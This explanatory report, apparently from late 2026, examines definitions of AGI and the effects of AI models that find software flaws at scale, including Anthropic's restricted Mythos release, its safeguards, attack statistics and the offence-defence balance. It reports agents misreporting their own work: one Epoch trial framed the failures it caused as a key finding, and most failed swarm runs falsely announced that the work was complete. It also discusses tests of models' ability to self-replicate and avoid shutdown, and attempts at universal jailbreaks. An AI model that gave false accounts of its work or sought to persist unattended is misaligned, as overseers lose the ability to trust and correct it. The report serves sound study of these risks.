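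*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the averaging because excellence in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A model that could never retain anything new might still score 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised professional know-how. Their definition also excludes autonomous agency, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, and does not make clear whether good performance in response to prompts is enough. For judging hazards, the biggest gap is probably at the top of the scale. Full marks require only the abilities of a well-educated adult, so they do not show whether a model can do things that few such adults could, such as break into a power company's computers.

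### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no definition of AGI can capture what people care about, which is its expected effects on the world. A definition has to describe the system itself, but the effects depend heavily on how people use it. Their essay, AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, appeared in 2025, when some commentators were already calling OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently.

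They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and affected the war at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediate in its effects. They also fault each of the usual kinds of definition. OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world, so nobody can test for it in a laboratory. For example, an AI cannot outperform medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions that require true understanding are hard to check because understanding is hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests but aren't very useful.

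Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, how well a system does the tasks people set it, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. A model that writes excellent code is capable, and it becomes powerful if its owner gives it a bank account and control of a factory. On this view, people can keep control of even very capable systems by limiting the systems' power. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't assume that AGI would soon improve itself into something far more intelligent than people. A system could count as AGI and be a long way from improving itself, or it could improve itself without counting as AGI. They accept they could be wrong about the limits of self-improvement, and want early warning systems for it.

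Events have mostly supported them about the label. For years, declaring AGI would have had at least one definite consequence, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to its technology by doing so. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, the two companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the new principles OpenAI published that month put less emphasis on AGI than its charter did.

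The argument is less reassuring about a release, though. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades because industries are slow to adopt new technology, but a criminal gang with a useful model does not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it. If a model's power is distinct from its capability, someone also has to decide how much power it gets. The developer can decide while it hosts the model, but after an open release every user can, and some will want the model to run unsupervised.

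### Harms and the capabilities they need

Some harms require an AI to have a lot of power, while others require only that it answer questions well. The harms also differ in how broad the AI's abilities must be.

| Feared harm | What the system must be able to do | Breadth or one strong skill? | What people can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Read code, predict how it will fail and test the prediction | One strong skill | A target |
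| Helping to make a weapon | Give expert advice in one field and correct the user's mistakes | One strong skill | Materials, equipment and practical work |
| Surviving and spreading unattended | Get money and computers, run copies of itself, repair faults and avoid shutdown | Several skills, all reliable | Hardware, accounts and repairs |
| Replacing workers broadly | Do most office work to a professional standard and learn on the job | Breadth | Checking and correction, at a cost |
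| Automating AI research | Program, run experiments, choose good questions and judge the results | Several skills within one field | Good questions and judgement |

A model that is excellent at finding software flaws can be dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else. Such a model may well be good at other things too, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with this one hazardous skill. Helping to make a weapon also takes a single strong skill, but mistakes are harder to catch. An attacker can test a software exploit and see at once whether it works, but someone who follows bad advice in a laboratory may waste months or poison themselves.

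Broad replacement of workers is the harm closest to OpenAI's definition of AGI. An AI that does 90 per cent of an accountant's tasks may only make the accountant faster, because somebody still has to do the rest. Employers also have to reorganise work around the AI, which tends to be slow.

Surviving unattended and automating AI research are intermediate cases. Each requires several abilities at once, though not unrelated ones such as writing good poetry or diagnosing a rash, and a serious weakness in one required ability can make the whole effort fail. For example, an AI that is good at earning money will not survive unattended for long if it cannot keep its server running.

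An AI needs to be much more reliable to cause harms that require a long series of correct steps than to cause harms that require only one success in many tries. Suppose that staying online for a year takes an AI 100 steps, that it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and that any mistake ends the attempt. Its chance of lasting the year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Now suppose that an attacker's model has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw each time it tries. After 100 tries, the chance that it has found at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

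Real attempts aren't independent in this way, and an AI that notices its own mistakes can often correct them. Even so, an AI's unreliability protects society quite well when the AI has to get everything right, but much less well when someone using it needs only one success.

### One model under several definitions

A hypothetical model, M, gets full marks on all ten abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues when a person prompts it. It can also find software flaws that expert testers have missed. But if its owner leaves it to work alone on a month-long project, it usually loses track of the goal and fails.

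M is an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because its score is 100 per cent. But it cannot work unsupervised, so it does not meet Aguirre's definition or the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires a highly autonomous system.

M's hazards are the same whichever definition is used. It would be very useful to a criminal looking for software flaws. It might help someone make a weapon, depending on its knowledge of the relevant field, which its score does not measure. It probably could not survive by itself for long. It would help many more workers than it replaced and speed up AI research without taking it over.

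Suppose M's developer then disables its hearing. Its score drops to 90 per cent, so it no longer qualifies as an AGI under the one definition it had met, but it still finds the same flaws. A law against releasing AGI might therefore stop covering M, even though a hospital whose software has those flaws would be no safer.

But M's hazards would change if it became good at month-long projects, because surviving unattended, replacing workers and automating research all depend on sustained work. Of the things the definitions differ on, autonomy is therefore the most important to test before a release.

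### Uneven ability in late 2026

Real models are also better at some tasks than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that, on an index the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The gaps are much wider between tasks with a clear right answer and tasks without one.

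ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, was one of the hardest tests with clear answers. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each test is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the aim. Scores depend on how many moves the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that people could solve all the games and that the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

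Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions. With a different harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes that score to OpenAI's software. By December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent, but again only with a special setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

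Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with gains from its harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. That worry is reasonable when measuring intelligence, but the higher score, with the harness, is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because users will build the best harness they can. If the weights are open, users can keep improving the harness for years after the developer has finished testing.

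*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) disputed claims by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about Astra being AGI. Marcus was impressed by the ARC result but did not consider it proof of AGI, and he expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world work. An October 2026 EconoTimes article similarly pointed out that neither score shows whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most paid work.

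Epoch AI tested how well models do paid work by giving them tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. An employee who handed in work of that quality would have had to revise it.

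The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. In one trial experiment, Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

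Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newest from both companies. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of them met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests.

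These are the tasks of one small research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about jobs like nursing or plumbing. They are also a better guide to whether AI can replace workers than to whether it can help criminals, because a criminal may be satisfied with the two-thirds that the AI gets right, while an employer needs the whole job done properly.

The most detailed evidence on automating AI research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers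 as they would for a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

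But the agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most of the technical faults they met. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, people who study AI for a living, and nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, which makes it less likely that one particular model or its software caused the failures. Both models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better.

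It is also unclear how much AI research needs the judgement that the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks with a clear measure of success, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The researchers do not know how much of the leading companies' progress comes from such tasks and how much from open-ended research. If most of it comes from such tasks, AI could greatly speed up its own development while still writing papers that experts reject.

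Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI may become dangerous to computer systems well before it can replace most workers. A computer can check whether a model has found a software flaw, so the model can practise this over and over in training. Running a company or choosing a good research question is much harder to practise this way.

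### Surviving without help

Aguirre expects an AGI to survive and spread unaided, but he does not test the claim. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute tested the skills this would require with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The Institute concluded that the five models it tried posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, though they could do many of the necessary tasks and were improving quickly. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

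Models have become much more capable since then, so these results are better read as a minimum for current models. The more recent experiment with research papers happened to involve some of the same skills. The agents worked for six days, kept track of their spending, used email and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. But people had given them the money and the accounts, and had to fix one software bug that the agents could not get past. Both agents also managed resources poorly, finishing with more than half of their model budget unspent even though their papers fell short of their own standards. An agent that had to pay for its own server would need a much better sense of what it could afford.

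Agents also often fail to notice that something has gone wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of ten models in which 641 of the 849 failed runs, or about 75 per cent, still ended with a message that the work was complete. This weakness would make it hard for an AI to keep itself running for long, because it could believe its backup copy was running when it wasn't.

A willing person could make up for most of these weaknesses by passing the identity check, opening the bank account and restarting the server whenever it stopped. With such help, an AI might persist and spread well before any model could do so alone.

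## What happened when AI became able to find software flaws at scale?

An AI model needs only one strong skill to find software flaws, and in 2026 several companies built models that had it. The results are the closest thing so far to a test of whether society can withstand a powerful AI system. The test is imperfect because the companies released the strongest of these models only to selected organisations or with safeguards.

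### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

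An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at writing exploits. In one experiment, it turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

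Anthropic was worried because banks, hospitals and power grids run on software with many undiscovered flaws, which until then only a few experts could find and exploit. It also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and wanted to test new ones on a less capable model first.

Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, so withholding its own would protect people only briefly. It started Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Eleven other organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

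Calling a product too dangerous to release is also good publicity. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the software developer Willison (2026) acknowledged this but thought the caution was justified. He looked up the OpenBSD fix in public records and confirmed that the code around it was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, who said that the flaw reports people produced with AI had gone from obviously wrong to good within about a month. Many of those reports presumably came from models already on sale, so Mythos Preview was probably not the only model that could find real flaws.

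### The first results

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical) in important software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

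Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and estimated that 6,202 were serious. Six independent security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6 per cent were real and confirmed 62.4 per cent as serious, so over a quarter were real but less serious than the model had estimated. If the same share of all 6,202 are serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

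By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Anthropic gave three reasons why the number was so low:

- Many reports were recent. By convention, maintainers get 90 days before the finder publishes the details of a flaw.
- Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches.
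- Maintainers had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. Companies that could fix their own code were much quicker. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

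The first reason should matter less as time passes. On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public tally showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12 per cent. That figure covers minor flaws as well as serious ones, so it isn't comparable with May's 14 per cent. The tally also includes 3,225 reports that no outside firm had checked, some of which may be wrong, and an unknown number that were only days old. But the 90 days had run out for everything Anthropic reported before August, so recent reports can't explain the whole backlog.

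Those reporting the flaws also fell behind. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws as real, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports of flaws confirmed this way. Somebody else had already reported some of the rest. Anthropic also says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws that they have not had the capacity to report.

### How unpatched flaws pile up

In this invented example, an AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. A volunteer team maintains a program that hospitals use to exchange patient records. The program has 240 undiscovered flaws. The AI starts finding 40 a month, and the team can fix 10.

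| End of month | Found so far | Fixed so far | Known but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 6 | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 12 | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| 24 | 240 | 240 | 0 |

The AI has found all 240 flaws by the sixth month, but the team needs another 18 months to finish fixing them. The flaws were there from the start, so the program itself never gets less secure. The danger is that somebody else will find them before they are fixed. Criminals who get a similar AI at the end of month six will have 180 unfixed flaws to find, but by the end of month 24 there will be none left.

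Much depends on the order in which the team fixes flaws. Suppose that 36 of the 240 flaws are serious and that the AI finds six serious ones a month. A team that always fixes serious flaws first will never fall behind on them, and its backlog will contain only minor ones. But Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

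The example leaves out that programmers keep writing code with new flaws, and that hospitals are only safe once they have installed the fixes. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies take weeks or months to install fixes.

That delay has become more dangerous, because publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) warned in September that AI is good at working backwards from a fix to an exploit, so people have to install updates immediately. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one Anthropic test, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A team that works through its backlog faster may therefore put hospitals that are slow to install updates at greater risk for a while.

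### Models of this class reach the public

Anthropic soon had competition in this field. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, just over two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and followed it on 7 May with GPT-5.5-cyber and its own programme for trusted partners.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that Anthropic had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had.

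A week later Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale. Nolan (2026) called it a considerable step for a company that had initially deemed such models too dangerous to release. Anthropic's solution was to offer the same underlying model in two versions:

| Version | Who could use it at launch | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone who paid | Full safeguards, with filters for risky requests |
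| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Some of the safeguards removed |

Fable 5's filters are classifiers, programs that check what a user is asking for. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI. Cybersecurity requests are difficult to filter because a defender who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may ask for much the same thing. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much.

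Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, so it monitored use of the model and kept customers' data for 30 days for investigations.

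The safeguards had been in public use for three days when the government's June order shut both models down. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the trick that apparently worried officials, and that the demonstration revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account to go on.

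Trusted cyber defenders were the first to regain access, to Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary had allowed this by 27 June, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Schenck, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*). Anthropic had meanwhile added another classifier to block attempts to write exploits (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

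In October, Anthropic replaced the division between partners and everyone else with three levels of access for security professionals. It still released separate Fable and Mythos versions of its 5.2 models in November.

Filters like these offer no protection once a model's weights are public. An alternative is to remove dangerous material from the data before training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported in October that the Chinese company Moonshot had done this with cyberattack material. This lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

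A likely explanation is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and Moonshot could hardly remove those from Kimi without ruining it. Still, Kimi's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If the tasks it failed were the hardest ones, the filtering may have helped more than the scores suggest. But users can retrain the model on whatever Moonshot left out.

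### How big a leap it was

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5, which did as well as Mythos Preview on several cybersecurity tests, had been released without causing a disaster.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though this estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion about how the two models compare arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed very close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to separate the models, since both scored near the maximum.

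Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The partners found far more than before, but they were searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free use. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. AISLE, a security start-up, said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as examples. However, recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

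Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was an unusually hard test because experts and several AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The result weakens the claim that Mythos Preview has unique abilities, but it is encouraging for defenders. It suggests that a project can run low on flaws that even a very strong AI can find if people keep checking and fixing it, though few projects get as much attention as curl.

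Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, both of which save time for the people who check the reports. Epoch still expected that if these abilities became widely available, people would have to patch software much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

### Attacks since April

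Disclosures of software flaws have risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the main public catalogue of flaws gained an average of about 4,000 entries a month in 2025, 5,923 in March 2026 and 17,223 in November. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) reports that well-known organisations such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux project disclosed about 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026) cautions that some of the increase may have come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

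Disclosure is mostly good news, since it usually leads to a fix. Counting the flaws that attackers have exploited is therefore a better way to tell whether they have benefited than counting the flaws disclosed. Google's threat researchers counted exploited flaws for January 2025 to August 2026, and Markovic (2026) summarised their results in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The security company VulnCheck keeps a separate and longer list of exploited flaws, which Poireault (2026) covered for the first half of 2026 in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*.

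| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 (to August) | Markovic |
| Those exploited before the software's maker knew of them, per month | 8 | 11 (to August) | Markovic |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk, per month | 2.3 | 9.4 (to August) | Markovic |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (to June) | Poireault |
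| Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% (to June) | Poireault |

According to Google, attackers exploited about two-thirds more flaws per month than in 2025, and about four times as many high-risk ones. Most of the growth came from flaws that were already public. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to turn published information into exploits more quickly.

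They also described a case in which attackers used a defender's discovery. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw, and five more groups joined within a week.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had for the first time identified a criminal using what it believed was an AI-developed exploit for a flaw not yet publicly known. The criminal had planned to use it on a mass scale.

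VulnCheck's figures are more reassuring. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, or 1.3 per cent, about the same proportion as for flaws in general. Only 126 of Glasswing's findings had appeared in the public catalogue by then, and attackers had exploited one of them. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200, even though many more flaws were being published. VulnCheck's researcher, Patrick Garrity, concluded that leading AI models had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers.

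The two sets of figures are compatible. Attackers have exploited more flaws and become faster at it, but the number of flaws exploited has grown much less than the number disclosed. Google found that attackers had exploited only one in 431 flaws disclosed in 2026. Something other than a shortage of known flaws must be limiting attackers.

It is much harder to say whether models like Mythos caused the rise. Google's comparison combines the first three months of 2026, before the announcement, with the five months after it. The BeyondTrust attacks took place in February, before the announcement. Attackers may also have exploited more flaws because more were public, without using AI themselves. VulnCheck's data stops in June, less than three months after the announcement and before most of Glasswing's findings were public.

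Neither list measures losses. One exploited flaw might let attackers into a single office or thousands of hospitals. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year and said the figure was hard to estimate, so an increase of several billion dollars could easily go unnoticed. A collapse of hospitals or banks would be noticed, and none had happened eight months after the announcement. But restricting public access did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

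The result is good evidence that society can cope with a staged release, in which defenders get a strong model first and the public gets a filtered version. It is much weaker evidence that society could cope if everyone got the strong model on the first day, because nobody released it that way. Such a release may still happen, because open-weight models are improving quickly at these tasks.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

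The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, announced on 5 December 2026, said that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No ordinary patch can fix this problem. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them. Online banking, software updates and medical records all depend on it.

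The companies told the US government first. They have not named the affected methods or explained how they found the weaknesses, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed there was no immediate threat, and confirmed that the discovery was new, valid, and relevant to methods now in use. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit covered.

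To fix a flaw in Firefox, Mozilla changes one program and users install the new version. But an encryption method is a shared standard, so a weakness in its mathematics affects every product that uses it, even if the product's programmers made no mistakes. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail together because they share a component or weakness.

Everyone then has to move to a different standard, which is slow because both ends of a connection must support it. A bank cannot drop the old method until its customers' phones can use the new one. A hospital may have to replace scanners and pumps that cannot support the new standard. Completing the switch does not protect messages that somebody intercepted and stored earlier.

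The United States had already adopted replacement standards designed to resist future quantum computers, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch.

Secrecy may give everyone else some time, but nobody knows how much, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same without warning anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. They still need months, even though they know exactly what is wrong and have plenty of engineers. A small hospital that has to wait for its suppliers will probably need much longer.

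## Do attackers or defenders gain more from widely available AI?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders first because a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who exploit them. If everyone has such a model, the result depends on which side can do more with it. Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) informally describes it as how easy it is to attack compared with defend. It is often measured by cost. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. A technology that lets the attacker succeed with $2 million shifts the balance towards attack.

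The balance depends on who is attacking whom, and for what purpose, so AI could make banks harder to break into while making schools easier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all.

The balance between attack and defense is also hard to observe. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that the rate of deaths in conflict does not measure it, because attacking could become much easier without more people dying, for example if states had fewer reasons to fight. The paper is responding to people who take comfort from the lack of a clear long-run trend in that rate.

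### What moves the balance

Suppose a hospital's patient records program has a flaw. If the program's makers find it before criminals do, they can fix it before anyone attacks. The fix may take an afternoon, or it may require replacing a scanner that can't run newer software. It doesn't protect the hospital until somebody installs it, which may take weeks. Who gains more also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Stopping 99 attacks out of 100 is enough for credit card fraud, but not when a single attack can kill millions.

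AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, and it can help write the fixes, but it cannot make a hospital install them or pay for a new scanner. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, notes that older kinds of AI mostly helped defenders, who used them to respond to attacks as they happened. It warns that the newest models may favour attackers instead, and gives the growing cost of running them as one reason.

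### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides search harder for flaws. In their simplest model, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws. The attacker benefits only from flaws the defender has missed. Since the defender has found any given flaw with probability D/N, the attacker has, on average, A × (1 − D/N) flaws to exploit.

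The middle column of this table applies the formula to a system with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The right-hand column changes one assumption.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix a quarter of their finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 70 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

When each side finds only 10 flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender misses nearly all the flaws the attacker finds. More searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws. After that, the defender is missing so few that the attacker's advantage shrinks, and it disappears once the defender has found them all.

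Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground wars. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because an invader can go through the gap. France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have done better.

Better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so AI moves both sides down the table. Nobody knows how far down they are. A flaw survived in OpenBSD for 27 years, which suggests that much software is still near the top. Curl may be near the bottom, since Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. If attackers and defenders use the same model, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and defenders have to find them faster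 than they appear.

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. The backlog of flaws that Anthropic reported shows that this is too optimistic. The right-hand column therefore assumes that defenders fix a random quarter of the flaws they find, and that attackers can use any unfixed flaw they have found. Under these assumptions, more searching helps attackers at every step down the column. It would start to help defenders only if they fixed more than half of what they found. Because a backlog shrinks with time, the column better describes the months after a powerful tool arrives than the long-run outcome.

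Expert assessments are broadly consistent with this. In *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe the possible changes as significant and difficult to measure. They expect AI to favour attackers in the near term because it can easily speed up tasks such as finding flaws, writing exploits and deceiving people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders could eventually gain more than attackers if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, but considers this far from guaranteed.

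### The precedent of automated flaw-finding tools

Kapoor and Narayanan think society has already coped with a similar change. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point to two kinds of tool that automatically search software for flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and records which ones crash it. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would make a program follow each path through its code.

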